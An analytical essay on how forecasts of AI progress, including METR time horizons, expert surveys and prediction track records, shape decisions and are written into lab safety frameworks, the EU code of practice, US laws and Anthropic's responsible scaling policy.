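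Numbers that people just happen to see have little or no effect on their estimates. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, published on Replication Index, reached that conclusion, as did David Shanks and colleagues in 2020, and the larger review also found reduced or absent effects. A reader who scrolls past "AGI by 2028" may therefore be unaffected, but answering "Will AGI arrive before or after 2028?" involves the comparison that produces anchoring. Journalists, pollsters and conference hosts often ask such questions.

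In the wheel experiment, two numbers 55 apart produced median answers 20 apart, a ratio of about 0.36. If AGI dates worked the same way, asking one group about 2028 and another about 2048 would separate their median forecasts by about seven years. Menon and Zhang's experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Their earliest and latest dates were 34 years apart, which at the same ratio would have separated the groups' estimates by about 12 years, but the dates made no meaningful difference to when people expected job losses. This may be because they hadn't first asked participants to compare their own estimate with the date.

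A wheel of fortune also carries no information about Africa, whereas a lab that has tested unreleased models may know something about AI, so a person who moves towards the lab's date could be anchoring, learning or both. Irrelevant details can influence specialists too. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers' own forecasts change with the wording of the question. When a date is widely repeated, the greater danger is probably that people treat ten reports of one forecast as ten forecasts. None of these experiments measures that, because they record answers within minutes of a single exposure. Years of repetition could make a date feel established, or people could grow tired of it, especially once earlier dates have passed.

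### Decisions that no experiment has tested

There seems to be no published experiment in which lab leaders or ministers received different AI timelines and then made a decision about AI. Lab leaders and ministers are too few for a conventional trial, and no board would let a researcher randomise its briefing papers. But there are more officials who write ministers' briefings, and Vivalt and Coville have shown that people in similar jobs will take part in experiments. A researcher could give half of these officials a forecast centred on 2028 and the other half one centred on 2040, then ask them all to divide a real budget between projects with short and long lead times.

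The existing experiments also have each participant decide alone, so they can't test whether a forecast coordinates people. In the game with two developers, a public date worked because each developer knew that the other had heard it too. To test this, a researcher could give a group of chip suppliers the same forecast, telling half of them that their customers and competitors have also received it and the other half that it is confidential. If more suppliers in the first half say they would begin work, while both halves give the same date for AGI, the forecast has changed their plans without changing their predictions.

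## Track records: how AI forecasts have turned out

The weight a decision-maker should give an AI forecast depends partly on how wrong such forecasts usually are, and in which direction. Nobody can yet grade forecasts of AGI. Forecasts made a year or two ahead have mostly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, while many of the best-known predictions about jobs have expected change too soon.

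### Decades ahead

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions had much the same spread of dates as non-experts', and also resembled older predictions that had already failed. They also tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

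The median respondent to the survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The term meant AI able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the same term means something harder to achieve, machines that outperform people at every task without help. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the median forecast for such machines moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

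Neither year is as precise as it looks. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The years also depend on how the answers are analysed. Each participant gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must make several judgement calls to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. The 13-year shift is more trustworthy than either date because both editions asked mostly the same questions.

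The long run of revisions toward earlier dates also suggests that forecasters have reacted too slowly to new evidence, since people who take in evidence properly shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. On Metaculus, the estimated wait for AI to pass certain tests of AGI fell from 50 years to five. Forecasts from compute-based models also moved earlier. But all these forecasters were watching the same new AI systems come out, so their agreement adds little evidence.

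### Why nobody can grade an AGI forecast yet

The 2023 survey put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027 at 10%. Either outcome would fit that forecast, since one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen. We would need about 25 separate questions to tell a forecaster whose 10% events happen 10% of the time from one whose 10% events happen 30% of the time. AGI's arrival is a single event, and people may well disagree about whether it has happened.

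Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey of predictions for that year. People with short AGI timelines did about as well as people with long ones, so scores on these easier questions don't settle whose AGI date to believe.

### Eighteen months ahead

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

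| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
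| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On both tests, Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In late 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

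Participants in forecasting tournaments have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published the first accuracy results from a tournament it held in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

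The Institute now also surveys a standing panel of 339 experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If that 60% is spread evenly over 15 years, only about 3% falls in the ten months or so before OpenAI published its solution, so the forecast is less impressive than it now sounds. About half of the variation in the panel's answers came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so an official who consults a single adviser, however candid, hears only about half of the uncertainty.

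Todd gives two reasons for having predicted slower progress than occurred. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread the early benchmark scores. When scores grow exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay low until shortly before AI masters a test. Other forecasters had already had a warning that scores could rise this quickly. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath in late 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025.

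Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded some of Todd's own, though the grades are unflattering. I worry more that the misses aren't independent. The worst are in maths and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, and one unexpected advance in training models on such problems could have caused most of them. The misses are good evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress in that period, but weaker evidence that they will do so in the next.

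### METR's time horizon

Forecasters most often extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by running the model on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve that shows how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

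METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, had doubled about every seven months for six years. The paper predicted that in under five years AI would complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January with more tasks, again found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

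The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Extrapolating the seven-month doubling trend from there gives about 7 hours by November 2026, while a doubling time of 131 days gives about 25 hours and one of 3.6 months gives about 47. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks. The seven-month extrapolation would have been right that growth would stay exponential, which many people doubted, but too low by a factor of almost four.

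*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's original report had already mentioned a possible faster doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based on only six data points. Anyone extrapolating a trend has to decide how much past data to include, and the data alone don't settle that. A trend can also speed up because of something new, such as AI doing part of the research that improves AI.

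Forecasters who have just been surprised may trust the latest result too much and overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who built the Biological Anchors model and now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. A month later a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. At the current rate, November's horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 35 by the end of the year, which is within Cotra's original range and far below the revised guess. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks, and harder tasks produce shorter horizons.

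METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks in METR's January set, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

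Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a model can go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was under four minutes, so some of the growth since then was probably easier than it looked. This doesn't explain the growth in 2025, which was all above 30 minutes. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released that February, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, doubling every 3.7 months.

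### Forecasts that ran too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and has settled five. Four were wrong: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal in mathematics, which superforecasters had considered very unlikely. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about ordinary forecasters, but investors and ministers are more likely to have heard the prominent ones.

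Some forecasts about jobs have done particularly badly. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Most forecasters more sensibly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The consensus that expected slow progress was therefore right about the economy in the same months that it was badly wrong about mathematics. AI use at work and AI companies' revenue both grew faster than expected, so the lack of a large economic effect doesn't mean that people were slow to adopt AI. People overestimated how quickly use would lead to job losses.

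Part of the explanation may be that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. Real projects have vaguer goals than test tasks and depend more on other people, so the projections and the internal data don't measure quite the same thing. Even so, a company that plans its staffing around a 27-hour horizon should expect AI to do less of the work than planned.

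Even some careful forecasts have predicted faster progress in capability than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario would take 16 months.

Some apparent misses are harder to judge. Early in 2025 Miles Brundage wrote that AI capable of causing a very serious incident seemed likely to exist that year. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this "likely false" because there was no strong sign of it. But Brundage predicted a capability, and the lack of a disaster that year is only weak evidence that no AI could have caused one.

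### What the errors would have cost

Suppose that in March 2025 a lab wanted to finish a two-year security project by the time AI could do 40-hour software tasks. On the seven-month trend, that would happen in April 2028, so the lab would start in April 2026. On the trend METR reported in November 2026, it will happen in about January 2027, which would leave the lab exposed for 15 months until the project is finished.

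A second lab that expected the same capability in January 2026, a year too early, would have started at once, finished in March 2027 and been exposed for about two months. The two labs' forecasts were off by 15 and 12 months, so they would get similar marks for accuracy. A track record measures accuracy, so by itself it can't show that the second lab was much better prepared. With a perfect forecast, both labs would have started in January 2025, two months before METR published the trend.

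For a hospital, overestimating AI is the more harmful mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative news site Townhall, reports that Hinton has since admitted he was wrong about jobs. Radiologists take about five years to train after medical school, so a country that had followed his advice would have started running short of them around 2021 and needed another five years to recover after noticing.

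A planner could allow for both patterns by assuming that capabilities will arrive somewhat earlier than the consensus date and job losses later than the most prominent predictions. I would keep both adjustments small because they rest on only a few years of results, which forecasters have also seen and may already have taken into account.

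## Documents: forecasts written into safety frameworks, codes and laws

Because AI forecasts are sometimes too early and sometimes too late, labs and governments should make commitments that don't depend on a date. If-then commitments are an attempt at this, but someone still has to decide how often to test, how much margin for error to leave and when to start building safeguards. Each decision relies on a forecast.

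### Agreeing on a condition instead of a date

Two members of a company's board disagree about whether next year's models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. One puts the chance at 60% and the other at 5%. They will probably never agree to spend $30 million on safeguards now, but they might agree to spend $2 million on tests and build the safeguards only if a model turns out to have the capability. The worried member expects this policy to cost $20 million on average and the sceptic expects it to cost $3.5 million, so both can consider it reasonably priced.

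This is Karnofsky's main argument for if-then commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applied it by pairing each capability threshold with required safeguards. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, Anthropic had to protect the model against misuse and against theft by attackers other than hostile states.

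The agreement lasts only if the safeguards are quick to build. If they take nine months and must be ready when a model crosses the threshold, the board has to approve the $30 million while the tests still show nothing dangerous. The sceptic would then be spending money on the basis of the other member's forecast, which the commitment was meant to avoid.

Board members can also agree on a condition and later disagree about whether a model meets it. Anthropic's rule was to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless staff could show that it was far enough below. This works best while the tests are clearly too hard for the models. Anthropic (2026) reported in its policy's version history that by February 2026 it found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but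 admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

Forecasts also influence which conditions a company writes down. Anthropic chose its thresholds partly on advice from expert forecasters, and version 2.2 of its safety framework detailed safeguards only for the nearer ones. The company expected to need a stricter standard for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and planned to describe that standard before training or deploying such a model. To do so, it would have to know before training a model how capable the model would be.

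### Forecasts between one test and the next

A test shows what a model can do now, but a company relies on the result until it tests again. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, a fourfold increase in effective compute could prompt a full round of tests. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. Six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements to an existing model could also prompt a full round. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no way to measure their effect.

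The testers also had to make "informal forecasts" of how likely the results were to improve before the next full round of tests. They had to estimate how much widely available techniques for getting more out of a model would improve, and how the model would do on the same tasks next time. Anthropic aimed to make these forecasts good enough to be "relied upon for risk judgments", which implies they weren't yet. It also left headroom in case someone stole a model, or fine-tuned it through an Anthropic product, and pushed it over a threshold in the following months. It said these effects were very difficult to estimate.

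The policy set no probability at which a forecast would require action. If a tester estimated a 40% chance that a model would cross a threshold before the next round of testing, the policy had no rule for what to do. At most, if a model was only just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could allow less than the usual fourfold increase in training until the stronger safeguards were in place.

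These documents show what a forecast is supposed to do, but seldom whether anyone used it. Anthropic's October 2024 review of the first year of its safety policy is an exception. Under the original policy, a model that passed its tests was supposed to stay below the threshold even with six times as much effective compute. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish this buffer. Its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, so staff had relied on observation and "rough predictions". The company thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

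The same review found that one round of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The longer interval probably improved the tests, but it also doubled the period a forecast had to cover, just after the company had found that it couldn't forecast with confidence.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because its leaders expected to cross the higher thresholds soon. One of the policy's thresholds now covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed.

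### How large the margin has to be

Suppose the length of software task that a lab's models can complete doubles every four months, and models become dangerous when they can complete 40-hour tasks. The lab tests its models every six months and takes nine months to build safeguards, which it starts building when a test shows a model above a lower trigger level. How low does the trigger have to be for the safeguards to be ready before models reach 40 hours?

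In the worst case, a model is just below the trigger at one test. The lab discovers that its models have passed the trigger six months later, and the safeguards are ready nine months after that. Capability has had 15 months to grow, so it has multiplied by

2^(15/4) ≈ 13.5.

The trigger therefore has to be about three hours, which is 13.5 times lower than the dangerous level. If the lab takes another month to run the tests and reach a decision, the trigger has to be 16 times lower.

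| Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Margin if capability doubles every 7 months | Margin if capability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 4.4 | 13.5 |
| 3 months | 9 months | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Shortening the interval between tests by a month reduces the required margin by as much as building safeguards a month faster. But even a lab that tested every day would need a margin of 4.8 if its safeguards took nine months to build.

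The margin also depends heavily on the forecast growth rate. A lab that planned on the seven-month doubling time METR first reported would set the trigger at about nine hours. If capability actually doubled every four months, its models would go from nine hours to 40 in about 8.6 months. The safeguards would be slightly late even if the lab tested the model on the day it passed the trigger, and more than six months late in the worst case.

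A large enough margin has a drawback too, because the safeguards will often be ready early, by up to six months in this example. A lab could instead use no margin and withdraw any model that reached the dangerous level until the safeguards were finished. It would then lose the use of the model for nine months, and might already have used it for six months without knowing it was dangerous.

Nobody can do this calculation for biological weapons, because there is no agreed scale for measuring how quickly a model's help with them doubles. Companies use easier tests as early warnings instead. Anthropic treated the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks as a checkpoint on the way to automating AI research, and aimed to have met, or nearly met, its next security standard by the time a model reached it. The checkpoint works like the three-hour trigger, but the policy gives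 no figure for the margin between the checkpoint and the dangerous level.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches "Critical", meaning it could create a new kind of severe threat, needs safeguards even during development.

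The Critical rule requires a forecast, because the company has to suspect that a training run will produce such a model before the run is over. In the 2025 version, as quoted by METR, OpenAI picks a point during development for testing "if justified by our forecasts and threat models". Forecasting was more prominent in the first version, from December 2023. In that version, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop, so that it would have lead time for safety and security measures, and to test again whenever effective compute more than doubled.

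OpenAI has also warned the public when it expected to reach a threshold. In June 2025 it said its coming models would probably reach High in biology, and about four weeks later it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. In December 2025 it gave a similar warning about cybersecurity, and about eight weeks later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first it treated as High in cybersecurity.

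Both warnings came true, but this is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because OpenAI itself decided when a model counted as High and both times applied the label as a precaution, without definite proof of the capability. The warnings also came too late for anyone who needed nine months to prepare. They were probably more useful for explaining the coming restrictions to customers and for giving security teams elsewhere a reason to hurry.

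OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The company said it had created the framework to identify progress and then plan what to do as capabilities emerged.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, built an explicit forecast into its tests. The company planned "early warning" tests that would show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing, and aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under version 3.0, which METR compared with other companies' policies in December 2025, the company assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities. Its testers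 also try to give a model the kinds of tools that people will probably build around it, so they have to predict what users will do.

### Differences between companies

Nine of the twelve companies in METR's survey say when they test. Their rules rest on quite different assumptions, as seven examples show. Naver is a South Korean internet company, G42 an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Magic a start-up that builds coding models.

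| Company | What prompts a test | What has to be true for the rule to work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements | Models don't gain too much in between |
| Naver | Three months, or a sixfold increase in performance | Computing power is a good guide to capability |
| Microsoft | Stages of training and deployment, and at least every six months | Its early indicators pick out the models that need closer study |
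| OpenAI | Deployments that might reach a threshold, or earlier if forecasts justify it | Staff can tell which training runs may be dangerous |
| Google DeepMind | First external deployment, or meaningful new capabilities | Routine benchmarks reveal the new capabilities |
| G42 | Preliminary benchmarks that can't rule out a dangerous capability | A model that scores below another company's safe model is also safe |
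| Magic | More than 50% on a programming benchmark | Models below that score are not yet dangerous |

If capability doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of 1.7 over Naver's three-month testing interval and 2.8 over Microsoft's six-month one. METR's excerpts from the policies include no calculation behind either interval, and the intervals look more like judgements about how much testing the staff can manage.

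METR's draft *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* sets out a more thorough approach for developers still behind the frontier. A developer would use scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its training compute, to forecast how much compute would take its models past each threshold. Staff would give the chief executive regular forecasts "in order to prepare the organization" and discuss their estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. Once its models reached the frontier, the developer would also have to argue, before training a larger model, that the new model would not cross a threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party would have to approve the argument.

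The outside approval matters most here, because whether training could go ahead would depend on the forecast, and the result would soon show whether the forecast was right. But the document is a template with blanks for the thresholds, so it is evidence of what METR considers practical, not of what any company does.

### A date for European regulators

The European Union's code of practice goes further than the company frameworks by requiring estimated dates. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has developers divide each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For each risk, the developer then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds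 the highest tier any of its models has reached.

The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it, which makes it more informative than a bare "AGI by 2028". Developers must also make their best efforts to monitor models already on the market to inform these estimates. The European AI Office, which oversees the code, receives the full framework within five business days of its confirmation, so officials can see dates that a company might not want to publish.

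Several other parts of the code depend on expected capability:

- A developer has to take action if it can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable, even if they are acceptable now.
- Its safety margin has to allow for improvements after testing and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a poor record is a reason for a wider margin.
- At least once a year it reviews whether its framework suits the models it expects to develop and release over the next 12 months.
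- Its report on each model describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ.

The lab in the worked example would have to look 15 months ahead, so the six-month and 12-month outlooks would both be too short. The timeline estimate has no such limit, so it is the most useful of these requirements for safeguards that take a long time to build.

Under the code, the AI Office also accepts that information about future developments is "subject to change". A developer's estimate is therefore a forecast and not a promise, or Delphic rather than Odyssean in the terms used for central banks. Developers can more easily give an honest date because they don't break the code if it turns out to be wrong. But an official who plans around that date has no claim against the developer if the capability arrives a year early.

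A larger weakness is that developers define their own tiers. Two companies that both name 2028 may be forecasting different capabilities, and either could postpone its date by making its next tier harder to reach. Martino Lena (2026) makes a related criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But developers still make the important choices about what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose that these are choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

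The taskforce of companies that signed the code considered combining different developers' estimates into a single industry forecast, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined forecast would give governments one date to prepare for and reveal less about any one company's plans. Each developer would also learn roughly when its rivals expect to reach the next tier, which could encourage a race.

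Some companies' frameworks now follow the new rules. METR (2025) published a sample framework based on the code, with a section for estimates of when models will reach higher risk tiers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a framework to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law. It sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If OpenAI follows the code in full, it needs a timeline estimate for each of these risks.

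### Training compute as a forecast in law

A law that applies to models above a training-compute threshold also contains a forecast, because legislators expect models trained at that scale to be capable enough to need regulating. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26.

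Compute has a big advantage over tests in that a law can apply before there is a model to test, because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold.

The relationship between compute and capability changes, however. If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using only about 1.1 × 10^24, and the law would not presume that its model posed a systemic risk. As computing power gets cheaper, more models also pass 10^25, including some far behind the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore miss some dangerous models and fail to single out the most advanced ones. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice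 Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that 10^25 covered every frontier model in July 2025 and that the number might change.

Companies partly avoid this problem by using effective compute, which accounts for better methods. But measuring it requires a developer's own test results, and Anthropic described the concept as fairly new and its measurement as an open research question. Legislators would have trouble writing it into a law that all companies must apply the same way.

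The EU and California have different procedures for updating the threshold. The Commission can change it through secondary legislation as algorithms and hardware improve, and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The European Commission's research service brought together experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to develop methods for deciding when a model might pose such a risk. In California, a state department has to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but changing them requires a new law. California officials therefore have a set time to check whether the forecast in the law still holds, but the Commission can act faster once it decides that a forecast is out of date.

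Otherwise, the state laws depend little on expected capability. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but not to estimate when a model will reach one. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. RAISE likewise focuses on published frameworks and incident reports rather than on when models will reach particular capabilities.

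### A Pentagon committee on the path to AGI

The United States has created an official body to study the path to AGI. Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the country's second-highest-ranking military officer co-chair the committee, which must meet at least every three months.

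The committee's duties include:

- analysing the "forecasted trajectory" of models and technologies that could enable AGI, over several time horizons
- assessing how adversaries may develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI
- writing a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist now
- estimating the money, staff and infrastructure that the department will need for AI, with measurable goals to guide its budget.

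The original U.S. Senate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Congress removed AGI from the name but kept it in the committee's duties. The section doesn't define AGI, so the committee has to choose a definition, and any date it gives for AGI will depend heavily on that choice.

Lawfare describes the committee's tasks as including forecasting AI development. The statute requires less, because members could satisfy it by analysing other people's forecasts, and they don't have to give a date or a probability. They must connect the analysis to spending, which most of the other documents leave out. This makes the work more likely to influence a decision, but several members run parts of the department that would receive the money, so they may benefit from a forecast that supports a larger budget.

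The Deputy Secretary must report the findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The legal authority for the committee ends on 31 December 2027. Congress has asked for only one report, so unless it extends the arrangement, no one will have to explain later how the report's forecasts turned out.

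## Insider testimony: expected capabilities and Anthropic's safety commitments

The fullest insider account of a forecast's effect on a lab is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic replaced its safety framework. Under the old framework, Anthropic had promised safeguards for models that did not exist yet. Karnofsky explains what happened when the company's leaders came to think those models might be only two years away.

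### Karnofsky's part in both policies

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR to develop and pitch the idea of responsible scaling policies, which is still Anthropic's name for its framework. Anthropic adopted its first one that September, before he worked there. He began advising the company on the policy about a year later and joined full-time in January 2025, with the policy as his main job. The next month he started pushing for a rewrite, and he later led the drafting.

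Karnofsky can report what colleagues discussed and how the old policy affected their work, but he can't establish what Anthropic would have done if its leaders had expected the same capabilities in 2040. He was also defending his own project, and one commenter objected that nobody was mentioning that he stood to gain financially, through his marriage, if Anthropic went public. He admits that the old policy put pressure on the company's risk assessments, which is unflattering to Anthropic but also supports his case for rewriting the policy.

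### A promise with no date

In 2023 Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic later explained that it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company was supposed to pause.

Because the policy named no dates, it was easy to overlook that Anthropic could keep its later promises only if they came due late enough. Karnofsky had seen part of this problem, since he already thought that no company could protect its model weights from a hostile state if transformative AI came very soon. He supported that goal anyway because he thought that companies would object to anything impossible, that some goals might prove easier than they looked, and that people would eventually "figure something out" if time ran short.

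Karnofsky says he wanted responsible scaling policies to push developers to do safety work, serve as a trial run for future regulation, and build wider agreement about the risks. He says a long voluntary pause was never one of his main aims. In its 2023 post introducing these policies, METR suggested that a developer might keep going if less careful rivals were racing ahead, as long as it openly admitted that doing so was no longer safe.

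### How ASL-3 got many teams to cooperate

One goal of ASL-3 was to make it harder to get Claude's help with chemical or biological weapons through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's researchers built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users type and what the model writes. Engineers then had to integrate the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them working as those systems changed. Other staff had to keep running costs down, deal with customers whose harmless requests were being blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that the partners who offer Claude on other platforms ran the same checks.

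The people doing this work had different managers, other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, the policy helped because everyone knew that Anthropic had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it. Anyone whose plans endangered the goal could expect resistance. Karnofsky reported to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, who followed the relevant decisions and met regularly with many departments. This resembles the coordination game with two developers, but inside one company. A team that works carefully on the classifiers wastes its effort if another team drops them to save money, so each team needs some assurance that the others will do their part.

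Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and published a report explaining why it thought they met the standard. Afterwards, when colleagues proposed weakening or changing a classifier, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic's defences would have been weaker without something like the policy, but he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort. Some other companies have since added similar classifiers for biological weapons, so Anthropic might eventually have built some anyway. Karnofsky also saw many departments cooperate on a goal that few businesses would normally put first, which is harder to explain without the policy.

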